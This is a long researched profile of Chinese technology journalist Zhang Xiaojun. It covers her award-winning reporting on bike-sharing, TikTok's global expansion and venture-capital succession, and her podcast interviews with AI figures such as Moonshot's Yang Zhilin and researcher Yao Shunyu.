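# Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺), Chinese technology journalist and host of the podcast Business Interviews (商业访谈录)

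## Who is Zhang Xiaojun, and what did she report before the podcast?

Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺) is a Chinese business journalist and the host of *Business Interviews* (商业访谈录), a podcast of two- to seven-hour conversations. In her show description, which Pod Engine's *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录* reproduces, she says she reports in depth on China's technology industry, covering AI, the big technology companies, venture capital and well-known people. Outside China, people mostly come across her name because many of her guests build or finance AI. In 2022 she published a very long account of how TikTok spread around the world. An English-language newsletter passed on its findings within about a week, so some people outside China will have seen her work earlier without noticing the byline.

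Two Chinese platforms matter to the show. Xiaoyuzhou (小宇宙), launched in 2020, is a podcast app where listeners subscribe to shows and comment on episodes. Its most popular podcast had around 440,000 subscribers in December 2022, according to China Media Project's *Author* page on the media scholar Fang Kecheng. Bilibili is a video platform that carries both long recordings and short clips.

The SOPA awards, which Zhang cites in her own biography, are the annual journalism prizes of the Society of Publishers in Asia, a non-profit organisation in Hong Kong. In 2023, SOPA received more than 800 entries across 21 categories and gave out over 100 awards (SOPA, 2023). Most categories have separate prizes for global, regional and Chinese-language outlets.

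### Bylines and employers

Her earlier work appears under several names. SOPA credited her in 2022 and 2023 as Jun Zhang (张珺), without the middle character 小, and in 2024 as Benita Zhang (张小珺). The TikTok story links the two Chinese names, because SOPA lists its author as 张珺, while the Chinese text of *How Does TikTok Do Global Expansion*, a post summarising the story in the newsletter Interconnected, gives 张小珺. The post's English text calls her "Zhang Xiaoyun". The technology site TechNode treats Benita Zhang and Zhang Xiaojun as one person. Pod Engine's page for the podcast lists two hosts, "张小珺Jùn" and "张小珺", but both are her.

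TechNode's *Author Archives* entry on Zhang lists two employers: the Chinese business magazine Caijing and Tencent News, the news service of the internet company Tencent. TechNode describes her subjects there as China's technology giants, venture capital and "social elites". The entry gives no job titles or dates.

SOPA's award lists are the best guide to the rest of her work history, because each round honours work from the year before and shows which outlet entered it. They place her byline at Tencent News in 2021, at Jiemian News (界面新闻), an online business news outlet, in 2022, and at Tencent News again in 2023. The simplest explanation is that she left Tencent for Jiemian and came back, but she may have written for Jiemian as an outside contributor. TechNode's biography of her doesn't mention Jiemian, which slightly favours the second possibility, though the biography is only three sentences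 long.

### Bike-sharing, 2021

The first of the SOPA winners was "Across the Ruins: The Bicycle Sharing Drama Has Not Ended" (穿越废墟：共享单车剧未终), which Zhang wrote with Li Siyi (李思谊) for Tencent News. Dockless bicycles had been among the most heavily funded ideas in Chinese technology in the second half of the 2010s. Of the two leading companies, Ofo ran out of money in 2018 as crowds of users demanded their deposits back, and the delivery company Meituan bought Mobike the same year. The daily press had already covered the collapse when Zhang and Li revisited it in 2021.

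The judges saw the industry's battle as a key indicator of the bust in Chinese technology investment (SOPA, 2022). They praised the number of interviews and the attempt to present all the players' views, which they thought extremely hard in such a polarised climate. Judges' comments on a winner are meant to be favourable, but these also describe a method of talking to every side of a business failure, including the sides that blame each other.

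### Inside TikTok, 2022

The next story, "Inside TikTok: Zhang Yiming's Epic Voyage" (TikTok内幕：张一鸣的巨浪征途), appeared in 2022 and is much better documented. Zhang Yiming (no known relation) founded ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The article ran to more than 22,000 Chinese characters, perhaps 14,000 words in English, and traced ByteDance's ambitions abroad back to at least 2015, before TikTok existed. Kevin Xu, who writes Interconnected and at the time ran global expansion strategy at the software company GitHub, thought outsiders had understood TikTok's rise poorly until the article came out. He wrote a post about its account of how ByteDance chose where to spend its money.

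ByteDance sorted every market outside China into five tiers. The top tier, "S" for strategic, held the United States, Japan, Britain and India, whose government later banned the app. Tier A was Germany and Brazil. Tier B had 15 to 20 countries, including France, Russia, South Korea and Indonesia, and tier C had another 20 to 30, including Thailand, Egypt and Argentina. Everything else went into "Others". Zhang drew a chart of the tiers and the reasoning behind each one. Much of that reasoning was based on population, GDP, the number of people with mobile internet, and the size of the digital advertising market. ByteDance also moved Russia and Latin America up because Kuaishou and Likee, video apps from Chinese competitors, were expanding there.

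In 2019, while TikTok was spending millions of dollars on Facebook advertisements, ByteDance hired many managers away from Facebook. According to the article, they brought internal data showing how many people in each country used Facebook daily and how much revenue an average user produced. ByteDance used the figures to fill tier B with countries whose commercial potential it might otherwise have missed. Xu added that the data was "possibly illegally obtained". In the Chinese version of his post, which a reader translated and Xu edited, the wording is closer to "very likely". The legal judgement in both versions is Xu's interpretation of her reporting, and his summary includes no reply from either company.

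The scheme was in full operation by early 2020. Zhang Yiming's own stated objective at the time, in the company's internal system of goals, was "No Gaps Allowed, Full Court Press". Every two months the company reviewed the tiers against results, and the cases that Interconnected took from the article show how this worked:

- Indonesia rose from B to A after TikTok found that about 10% of its users there made videos of their own, against 5% in China and 2–3% in Japan.
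- South Korea started in A, fell to C when growth in daily users disappointed, and later climbed back to B. Employees disagreed about the cause. Some put it down to Korean users' resistance to foreign products, others to an entertainment market that already offered people plenty.
- Iraq stayed in "Others", where TikTok spent nothing, and yet early in the pandemic the app reached 6 million daily users there, out of about 25 million people with mobile internet. TikTok had paid to win users in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Iraqis followed.

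The company drew a general rule from cases like Iraq about which countries watch which other countries' videos. Chinese videos are watched in East and Southeast Asia, Saudi videos in the rest of the Middle East, and American videos everywhere. If that is right, American users were worth more to TikTok than what it could earn in the American market alone, and it made commercial sense for the company to keep spending heavily to grow there despite intense political pressure.

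Details like these (tier lists, a founder's private objectives, staff arguing over a failure in Seoul) come from people inside a company. The judges in SOPA (2023) called ByteDance "notoriously low key" and credited the story to in-depth interviews and thorough research. Xu suggested that Meta, TikTok's main rival, might benefit most from the story, because it could apply the same ranking of countries to Instagram's short videos.

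There may also be English versions. KrASIA's *Zhang Jun* author page lists two articles about TikTok, one of them an interview-based piece on its chief executive, Shou Zi Chew. The other, *From Douyin clone to global sensation*, describes how ByteDance tested possible names for the app on users at length before Zhang Yiming made the final choice. The subject and the reliance on former employees both fit. However, KrASIA gives no biography and Zhang Jun is a very common name, so the match is likely but not certain.

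### A succession in venture capital, 2023

Her third winning story, also for Tencent News, came a year later. It covered the succession from Bob Xu (徐小平), a founder of the early-stage investment firm ZhenFund, to Anna Fang (方爱之). The headline called it the first succession story in Chinese venture capital. The judges in SOPA (2024) highlighted Zhang's "rare access to key sources", naming Fang and the investor Yusen Dai, and said this access let her tell a high-stakes business story in human terms.

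Access like this depends on the goodwill of the people a reporter writes about, and profiling charismatic investors who have agreed to talk is less confrontational than reporting that a company holds a rival's private data. Of the three stories, the TikTok one is the best evidence that Zhang will publish what a powerful company would rather keep quiet.

### The awards she claims

According to her show description, Zhang has won 13 journalism awards at home and abroad, including SOPA awards every year from 2022 to 2024. The SOPA claim is correct. She won the Award for Excellence, the top prize, for Chinese-language technology reporting in all three years, and shared the 2022 award with Li.

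| SOPA round | Her winning story | Outlet | Byline in SOPA's list | Honourable mention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Bike-sharing | Tencent News | Jun Zhang and Siyi Li (张珺、李思谊) | Initium Media, on a year of China's health codes |
| 2023 | TikTok | Jiemian News | Jun Zhang (张珺) | Initium Media, on the Chinese surveillance state |
| 2024 | Bob Xu and Anna Fang | Tencent News | Benita Zhang (张小珺) | Initium Media, on Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot |

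Zhang won the Chinese-language prize for technology reporting in each of its first three years, starting in 2022, when the category was new, according to GIJN, the Global Investigative Journalism Network. The other two finalists each year were Initium, a Chinese-language outlet founded in Hong Kong, which came second, and the Taiwanese magazine CommonWealth. SOPA's *Awards Finalists* (2023) lists CommonWealth's piece on Chinese surveillance in Taiwan, and SOPA's *Awards Finalists* (2024) lists its piece on Chinese electric cars.

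Among the runners-up, Zhang's entries are about companies, founders and investors, while Initium's three are all about state power, as exercised through health codes, surveillance and the censorship that shapes a chatbot's answers. The difference presumably reflects both her interests and the limits on what a reporter for a mainland outlet can investigate.

The other ten awards are harder to assess because she does not name them in the description. TechNode credits her with "more than 10" technology news awards, which matches her figure but may well come from her. She also calls the SOPA awards the "Asian Pulitzers", a nickname common among winners. The News Lens (2022), a Taiwanese outlet, used almost the same phrase when announcing the prizes it won that year.

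### Her own studio

Zhang now runs Language Is World Studio (语言即世界工作室), which produces the show, and calls herself its founder. She doesn't say in her show description when she founded it or why she left employment. The SOPA credits narrow the timing a little, since Tencent News was still publishing her work in 2023. The podcast's first episode dates from April 2022, so for a while at least she made the show while writing long features for a news organisation.

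## How did the podcast begin, and how did it turn to AI?

Zhang released the first episode of *Business Interviews* on 29 April 2022, according to Pod Engine. OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT seven months later, so she can't have started the show to follow the boom in large language models, which power such chatbots.

Podcast directories have little on the early episodes. Pod Engine lists 161 episodes up to 21 October 2026 but gives titles for only the latest three. A second directory, StationLM's *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*, has analyses of three other episodes, none older than December 2025. Pod Engine names Zhang as the publisher, and both directories carry her current description of the show, which credits her own studio. That description is recent, however, and does not show whether Tencent News or Jiemian had any part in the launch, or why she took up audio.

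Zhang didn't give up written journalism when she started the podcast. On 29 February 2024, nearly two years after the first episode, Tencent News published a transcript of her long interview with Yang Zhilin (杨植麟), the founder of the AI company Moonshot AI.

### The turn to AI

The directories lack titles from 2023, so they can't show which episode on language models came first, or whether the podcast turned to AI that year. There was plenty of AI news in China to cover. Yang told Zhang that Chinese founders had about one month, February 2023, to raise money for a large-model company, and then March and April to hire. By the middle of the year, according to Zhang, the Chinese technology world had abruptly gone from enthusiasm to asking when large models would make money. Moonshot released its first model and its chatbot, Kimi, that October.

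The podcast had clearly turned to AI by the end of 2025. The two directories together give titles for six episodes, published from December 2025 to October 2026. This is a small sample, but all six episodes deal at least partly with AI or robots. Three of the titles mention language models, the software that runs them or the companies that make them, and two more mention robots. The sixth episode is a conversation with Zheng Qingsheng (郑庆生) of the investment firm Sequoia Capital China, billed as economic history. According to the machine-made summary in StationLM's *126. 和红杉郑庆生聊* (2025), Zheng discussed web portals, the mobile internet and short video, then treated AI as the next shift.

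Other Chinese podcasters were covering AI. In October 2025, a research team at Fudan University and Xiaoyuzhou published *对话的力量* ("The Power of Dialogue"), a report on the public value of Chinese podcasts (李, 2025). AI was one of its three case studies, alongside the American election and a reality show about troubled marriages.

### Yang Zhilin in February 2024

Zhang interviewed Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, for Tencent News. Yang, born in 1992, had interned at Google Brain and Meta's AI laboratory and co-written Transformer-XL and XLNet, two well-known papers on language models (Tech Buzz China and AI Proem, *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)*, 2026). He received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2019 (Fortune, 2026). At the time of the interview, Moonshot was a year old and had 80 employees. Its only product, Kimi, could take in 200,000 Chinese characters at a time. Zhang reported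 that the company had just raised more than $1 billion in a round led by Alibaba, at a valuation of about $2.5 billion. Moonshot declined to comment on that.

She asked more than a hundred questions, most of them a single sentence. Some were small and factual, such as where Yang was on the night he worked out that he needed $100 million, and how late he stayed up. In others she raised his critics' arguments. The investor Zhu Xiaohu (朱啸虎) backed only AI applications and thought that spending more money would not help a company find customers. Yang replied that he was thinking about the next ten to twenty years, and that anyone who built only applications risked being crushed within a year by a better general model. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought that language models could not learn how the real world works. Yang accepted that these limitations were real but expected them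 to disappear once a model could take in every kind of data.

Yang's confidence rested on scaling, the observation that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data. When Zhang asked how likely scaling was to eventually fail, he said the probability was about zero. Moonshot was betting on long context, the amount of material a model can process at once. Yang compared it to a computer's memory and expected it to grow by several orders of magnitude. He expected two milestones within two or three years: a single architecture for text, images and video, and an AI that could keep improving without new data from people. He thought that in three years there would be "some degree of AGI", or artificial general intelligence, able to do many of the things people then did for a living.

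Zhang pressed Yang most on open models, which anyone can download and run. Yang said they were behind closed ones. She asked whether that was temporary, and when he said it didn't look that way, she asked why. He replied that talent and money gather around closed models, and that a company with a leading model would have little reason to give it away. Companies that had fallen behind might do so, he said, because their models were worth little anyway.

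Moonshot has since become one of the best-known publishers of open models. On 16 July 2026 it released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) describes K3 as the largest open model in the world, with overall ability close to that of the leading closed models. Yang partly anticipated this in his remark about laggards, since Moonshot was still slightly behind when it gave K3 away, but his view that the gap would last now looks wrong. K3 accepts a context of a million tokens, the word fragments that models process. That is perhaps five to ten times what Kimi could take in at its launch, well short of several orders of magnitude.

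### The second conversation

Several interviews with Yang circulate in English, and readers can easily credit Zhang with the wrong ones. The interview in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* is translated from the Chinese publication Overseas Unicorn, which ran the original on 21 February 2024, eight days before Zhang's. Tianyi, Penny and Guangmi, the investor who later appears on Zhang's show, conducted it. The Chinese outlet APPSO reported another set of questions and answers, from a November 2024 press event for Moonshot's mathematical model k0-math. AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder* draws on a podcast in which Yang talked about his old band and the Pink Floyd album that gave Moonshot its Chinese name, "Dark Side of the Moon", but there is no firm link between that podcast and Zhang.

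Zhang very probably conducted a later interview with Yang, which The AI Corner summarises in *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*. The newsletter doesn't name the interviewer, but it describes Yang returning to an image from an interview "a year ago", of climbing an unknown snowy mountain. He had used that image with Zhang in 2024, and she put it in her headline. The later interview probably took place in 2025, because it is about Kimi K2, a model from that year, although the newsletter's summary came out only after K3. It lasted 90 minutes, which is shorter than the two to seven hours the show advertises, but so was the episode with Zheng, at 103 minutes.

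If the interviewer was Zhang, she caught Yang after a real change of mind about how models improve. In 2024 he had told her that the only thing that worked in AI was predicting the next token at ever larger scale. By the K2 interview he accepted that good training data was growing too slowly to feed ever larger models, and he described two ways round the shortage:

- Moonshot had replaced Adam, the standard optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), with a newer one called Muon. Yang said that learning from one piece of data with Muon was worth learning from two with Adam, so that 30 trillion tokens did the work of 60 trillion.
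- The company was also putting more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The model produces its own practice material, so it depends less on text that people have written.

The change had begun by the November 2024 press event, where Yang said that scaling up pretraining on text had perhaps half a generation to one generation of progress left, and that the next gains would come from reinforcement learning. He still called this scaling, but by a different method.

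In the K2 interview, Yang also distinguished reasoning from acting. He compared a model that only reasons to a brain in a tank, which thinks for a long time without contact with the world until it delivers an answer. An agent searches, runs code, reads the result and decides what to do next. He thought Anthropic's Claude was a very good agent, although its reasoning was not especially strong. This distinction helps explain why he presented K2 as a move from conversation to action, whereas Kimi's selling point in 2024 had been reading long documents.

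His view of AGI changed less. He now called it a direction, said it would not arrive overnight in a single step, and hoped the mountain had no end. Even in 2024 he had spoken only of "some degree" of AGI and told Zhang that he most wanted to know its upper limit. He seems to have dropped the three-year forecast. He also acknowledged the danger a little more. When Zhang asked in 2024 what he would least like to see if AGI kept developing, he said he was optimistic and named nothing. In the later interview he still didn't expect AI to destroy civilisation, but he conceded that nobody could say there was no risk.

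### The large-model quarterly

Guangmi (广密) is Li Guangmi, the founder of the Chinese venture capital firm Shixiang (拾象). Zhang was already citing him in February 2024, when she asked Yang about Li's complaint that Chinese large-model companies were hard to tell apart technically. She and Li review the state of AI and make forecasts in the large-model quarterly (大模型季报), a recurring podcast series named after companies' quarterly reports to shareholders. Li is knowledgeable, but he also invests in technology for a living, so his forecasts aren't disinterested.

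The directories don't give a start date for the series, and StationLM analyses only one instalment, episode 127, so Li's forecasts can't be tracked from quarter to quarter. That episode, a year-end conversation, came out on 24 December 2025. Zhang announced three predictions in its title: an "AI War", two great alliances, and online learning as a third paradigm. Three days earlier she had published the episode in which, according to StationLM, Zheng argued that human behaviour is too unpredictable for precedent to be a reliable guide to the future.

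The war is commercial, and StationLM's machine-made topic labels describe its two sides as coalitions around OpenAI and Google. Ten months later the competition was fierce, but neither company was at the front. In late October 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) tried a new Kimi model and reported its score from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. Kimi had 55, and the best OpenAI and Google models in Willison's comparison had 53 each. He noted that no open or soon-to-be-open model had ever scored so well against the leaders. Kimi also cost half as much to use as Opus 5.5.

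A defender of the forecast could reply that alliances are about money and chips, and that Google is both a major investor in Anthropic and one of its chip suppliers, so Anthropic's lead counts partly for Google's side. Moonshot is harder to fit into the forecast. Fortune reported in July 2026 that the American company behind the coding tool Cursor had based one of its top products on Moonshot's K2.5, while Elon Musk's SpaceX was planning to buy Cursor for $60 billion. The article also reported Anthropic's complaint about rivals who use distillation, training one model on another's output, to acquire abilities at a fraction of the cost. Companies were fighting, as Li and Zhang had predicted, but they were also building on the work of their supposed opponents.

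Online learning is the most technical of the three predictions. The two paradigms before it are presumably pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, and reinforcement learning, since StationLM lists both among the episode's topics. In both, the developer normally finishes training and fixes the model's parameters before releasing it. With online learning, in the usual sense of the term, a model would keep changing its parameters as people used it, so it would retain what it learned without anyone having to repeat it.

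Yang had described a different solution to Zhang in 2024. He thought a model could adapt to each person by keeping their whole conversation history in its context, without changing its parameters. The products of late 2026 look closer to his idea than to Li's. The leading companies still sell numbered versions of their models, which suggests that most learning still happens before release. K3's million-token context also gives users far more room for conversation history than Kimi had in 2023.

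## What is the show like now, and how far does it reach?

By late 2026 *Business Interviews* is a video programme as well as a podcast. Zhang's interview with Yao Shunyu, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has English subtitles, which an opening caption describes as AI-made and "for reference only". The transcript in sozai.app's *Yao Shunyu* also includes corrections the makers added after filming. Zhang and Yao spoke in the first quarter of 2026, after Meta had bought the AI agent company Manus. The deal fell through before the episode came out, and the makers inserted a note about this three times.

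Zhang advertises conversations of two to seven hours. The episodes whose length is known are near the short end of that range. Two episodes from July and October 2026 have "3-hour interview" in their titles, and the one with Yao lasts more than two hours and forty minutes. The episode with Zheng Qingsheng is under two hours.

This is long even for Xiaoyuzhou, where the average episode lasts 59 minutes, according to the Fudan University report that 李 edited. But technology and business podcasts there often run two or three hours, and one of the leading shows, a film podcast, regularly runs four or five. The average user listens for 79 minutes a day, so a three-hour interview takes up more than two days' listening.

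Zhang released episode 127 on 24 December 2025 and episode 155 on 21 October 2026, or about one every eleven days. That is almost exactly her average since 2022, so she hasn't sped up to keep pace with AI news. Pod Engine describes the show as weekly, but she publishes that often only for short stretches. After the 28 July episode, she released five more by 3 September, none for the next six weeks, and then two within a week. Episode 155 was still the newest in early November.

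### Guests in 2026

Luo Fuli (罗福莉) runs the team behind MiMo, the language model of the phone and car maker Xiaomi. *Chinese AI prodigy Luo Fuli leaves DeepSeek for Xiaomi* (Ngo, 2025) reported that she came from the AI company DeepSeek and confirmed her new job in November 2025. *AI's Self-Evolution Threatens Work*, an AI-written summary of her conversation with Zhang, says it lasted three and a half hours and was Luo's first interview. If that is right, Zhang was the first to interview one of the best-known engineers in Chinese AI.

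In July she talked for three hours with You Kaichao (游凯超) of vLLM, open-source software that companies use to run language models for many people at once. StationLM's list of topics includes fundraising, managing an open-source project, and PagedAttention, vLLM's best-known idea. While a model writes an answer, it keeps intermediate results for all the text so far in the chip's memory. Older systems reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for each request, and much of it stayed empty. PagedAttention splits the results into small blocks that can be stored anywhere in memory, so the same chip can serve more requests.

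Zeng Ming (曾鸣), formerly Alibaba's chief strategist, appeared on the show in September to talk about industrial history. Zhang put his boldest forecast in the episode's title. He predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic will probably not be the big winners of the "native" era, which presumably means the period when companies build their products around AI from the start.

Both October episodes were nominally about robots. Lindon Gao, the founder of the robotics company Dyna, discussed the disagreements in his field, as well as Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* and the Ming-dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming. Zhang and Qian Cheng (钱程) of Ecovacs, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, talked about fathers, sons and the second generation taking over a family company. Zhang won a prize for a succession story in 2024, and she remains interested in how people inherit power despite her move into AI.

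### Two and a half hours with Yao Shunyu

Two prominent AI researchers surnamed Yao have almost the same full name. One left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent, and had already been on the show. Zhang's guest in this episode was the other, who trained as a physicist, spent a year at Anthropic and joined Google in the autumn of 2025. She began by asking him to assess his namesake and then himself. When she asked whether the other Yao had tried to recruit him, he said maybe. She asked why he hadn't gone, and he said he had wanted to learn something new more than to lead a project.

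She then suggested that the leading models had become interchangeable. Yao partly agreed, saying that models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored so similarly on the standard tests that a small lead was mostly noise, but that users could still feel a difference. He thought Claude was the best at using tools, OpenAI's Codex was catching up in coding, and Google's Gemini was perhaps better at pure reasoning.

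Zhang pushed harder on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that had become a sensation early in the year. Yao said it wasn't much of a technical advance, because models had been able to do such work since late 2025. She asked how it differed from Manus, and he admitted he had never understood the difference. She pointed out that Manus had sold itself to Meta and that OpenClaw's creator had gone to OpenAI, and asked if this didn't show that a product built on someone else's model can't stay independent of the companies that make the models.

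Yao saw two ways for a company to survive competition from the model makers. It could grow so fast that it had its own model before they reacted, as the coding company Cursor was trying to do. Or it could pick a market too small for them to bother with, as the image generator Midjourney did. When Zhang asked which he would choose, Yao said he'd want the big gamble but would secure a small win first.

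Asked whether progress was slowing, Yao said "not at all." He thought the cause was usually a bug when a bigger model improved less than scaling predicts and people concluded that scaling had stopped working or that the data had run out. The bug might be the wrong amount of training data for each model size, or an ordinary programming error. Zhang asked what sort of bugs he meant and how a team deals with them, and he described changing one suspected cause at a time.

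That is sensible engineering advice, but it is hard to disprove as an argument, since anyone can blame a plateau on an undiscovered bug. She didn't raise this objection. Yao did limit his claim, saying that he could see about four months ahead and that nobody in AI could see further.

Some of her best material came from small, concrete questions. She asked her guest how much of his code he wrote with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and he joked that she had nearly got him fired, because Google doesn't allow it. He said AI models did write at least 90% of his code, and that he could test ideas perhaps 20 to 50 times faster than a year or so earlier. He also worked longer hours, because there was always another idea to try. He imagined a future in which one programmer in a thousand did everyone's work for a hundred times the pay. When she asked what that programmer would be like,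 he said the number was only a figure of speech and that he was a well-known pessimist.

The most awkward moment concerned distillation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently accused three companies of training their models on Claude's output. Yao thought copying Claude's answers wholesale was unethical and rather stupid. Using rival models to help produce or grade a company's own training data seemed to him commercially doubtful but scientifically interesting, because models from different companies differ more than copies of one model do.

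Zhang asked which Chinese companies did which. Yao asked whether she could bleep out the names, and she agreed immediately. That is defensible, since Yao had never worked at a Chinese laboratory and said he was guessing, but viewers hear an accusation without learning which companies it concerns.

More than an hour in, Zhang said the main subject was how a physicist ended up in AI. She asked him about a false online claim that Tsinghua University had admitted him without the usual entrance exam. Tsinghua had actually lowered the score he needed after he passed a separate test. He got to take that test by bombarding an admissions officer with texts asking why it was only open to Beijing students.

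He was scathing about his doctorate at Stanford, in a branch of theoretical physics that experiments could no longer reach. He thought that senior people's opinions decided who was good at it, and that his own papers had practically no effect on the world. AI appealed to him because he could test his ideas.

### What she got out of him about Anthropic

Yao joined Anthropic in 2024, when the company had 700 or 800 employees and his team had about ten. The team worked on reinforcement learning, mainly to make Claude better at coding. Zhang asked why Claude had already been better at coding than GPT-4. He couldn't say. When she took this to mean there was a reason, he added that it was purely technical, that one team had probably found it by chance, and that the leadership had then bet the company on it. She tried again later and asked whether confidentiality agreements really went into such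 detail, but he would say only that the key was to do simple things more cleanly than anyone else.

Yao spoke more freely about how Anthropic made decisions. Two of its technical leaders, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, were also co-founders, so they could both convince the researchers and commit the company. Yao thought OpenAI couldn't do this, and that Google didn't need to because it has the resources to try everything. His first-hand account is useful, but he respects his former bosses' technical judgement and works for one of their competitors.

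When Zhang asked Yao why he had left Anthropic, he mentioned Amodei's hostility to China but called it a relatively minor reason. She asked for a percentage. He said 40%, then added that it was not the main reason but still a very big one. His other reasons were that the culture had suffered as the company approached 2,000 people and that he wanted to learn things it didn't do, such as generating images and video. Zhang's follow-up got a much clearer answer, but she didn't ask what Amodei had said or done that Yao objected to.

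She challenged him least on safety. Yao said that no organisation could stop AI any more, and that if Anthropic gave up, others would carry on and it would lose what influence it had. He said its strategy was to build the best model to have a say in the rules. He called this very naive, because several companies would have excellent models and none could bind the rest. He would prefer a self-enforcing system, like the balance of power between nuclear-armed countries.

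His criticism is stronger than his alternative, deterrence, which depends on each government controlling its own weapons and fearing retaliation. That doesn't help if an AI system escapes the control of the company that built it. Governments also negotiated treaties and inspections rather than relying on deterrence alone. Zhang then turned to Anthropic's progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Yao said researchers could do interesting work on relatively simple networks, but had nothing like a neuron-by-neuron explanation of the models people use.

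Her questioning was sharp again a few minutes later, when he said that AI would do its own experiments "very soon". She asked how soon, and whether he meant within four months. He said six to twelve months, which means by early 2027, then apologised for being vague and explained. AI was already speeding up his research, but it could not yet run an experiment, analyse the result, work out what had gone wrong and design the next one without help. He expected it to become able to do the whole cycle gradually.

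### What she thinks herself

Zhang's own opinions about AI come out in passing. She told Yao that for everyday problems, such as a cooking mishap, she prefers to ask Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, because it answers so fast. She wondered why American companies didn't care more about this, and teased him that Silicon Valley researchers looked down on it. Yao considered Doubao's voice the best in the world but said he had used it only once or twice, so this was one of the few exchanges in which she knew more about a product than her guest did.

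She also remarked that people seemed insignificant next to the experiments he was describing. She took no clear side in the discussion of safety. The comment there that AI will be even harder to stop in future may be hers or Yao's, because sozai.app gives both speakers the same label. Her questions aren't a reliable guide to her beliefs, because she often puts a strong claim to a guest to see whether he will accept it, as she did with the idea that models are interchangeable.

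In her show description, she invites listeners to explore a new world with her and hopes her interviews can keep them company on a lonely and unfamiliar road. She approaches AI there more as something to explore than as a cause to support or oppose.

### The audience in China

Pod Engine counts 17 ratings for the show on Apple Podcasts in the United States and 33 on Spotify, with averages of 4.5 and 4.8 out of 5. These ratings are weak evidence about its Chinese audience, because Apple keeps separate ratings for each country, Spotify doesn't operate in mainland China, and most listeners never rate anything. Pod Engine also gives the show 6 out of 100 for "authority", including zero for social presence and zero for YouTube, probably because Pod Engine covers little of the Chinese internet. Neither Pod Engine nor StationLM gives subscriber or play counts for Xiaoyuzhou, Bilibili or YouTube.

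The Fudan report gives a rough sense of what counts as a large podcast audience. Of the 1,540 Xiaoyuzhou hosts who completed its survey in 2025, 70.5% had fewer than 1,000 subscribers and only 2.14% had more than 50,000. The median was 189. The three episodes that Xiaoyuzhou's editors recommend to all users each day averaged only about 47,000 plays in 2024. These numbers are tiny by the standards of Chinese short video, so a podcast can be prominent among podcast listeners but unknown to most other people.

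Xiaoyuzhou's users are mostly well-educated and urban. Office workers in knowledge industries make up 45% of them and students 29%, and 58% live in the largest cities. Women account for 68%, although a technology programme may well attract a different mix.

The platform's editors also favour the kind of show Zhang makes. Interviews with specialists or famous people made up 29.3% of their choices in 2024, and AI dominated their technology picks. They told the Fudan researchers that they looked for depth and for subjects not covered elsewhere.

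The Fudan report built its case study of AI podcasts around Sora, OpenAI's video generator. It argues that podcasts bring together industry insiders and turn specialist knowledge into something the public can discuss. This works only if someone stops the specialist to ask what he means. In the report's chapter on the American election, a listener finds one expert hard to follow on her own but praises another show's host for getting her to clarify things at the right moments. Zhang often does this. She asked Yao what he meant by "on paper", and told viewers that she didn't know quantum physics either.

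Her format has more competition than it used to. In September 2026, Ding Xinyu (丁欣雨), hosting an editors' discussion at Jiemian News, which had published Zhang's TikTok story, quoted a complaint about an "interview surplus", in which everyone has a show and everyone is a guest on someone else's. Ding's main example was the many celebrities who had started video programmes that year. The complaint applies less to Zhang, since interviews in which a Google researcher explains why he left Anthropic are rare. But the forty minutes or so she spent mostly on Yao's schooldays and physics would test the patience of listeners who came for the AI.

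### Readers abroad

English-language newsletters were summarising her reporting as early as 2022, and readers who know no Chinese can now follow whole interviews through machine translation. This makes her guests much easier to quote and also easier to misquote. For example, sozai.app's transcript of her interview with Yao opens with a summary that lists the commoditisation of AI models as one of the main points, but the word comes from Zhang's question, and Yao replied that users could still tell the models apart.
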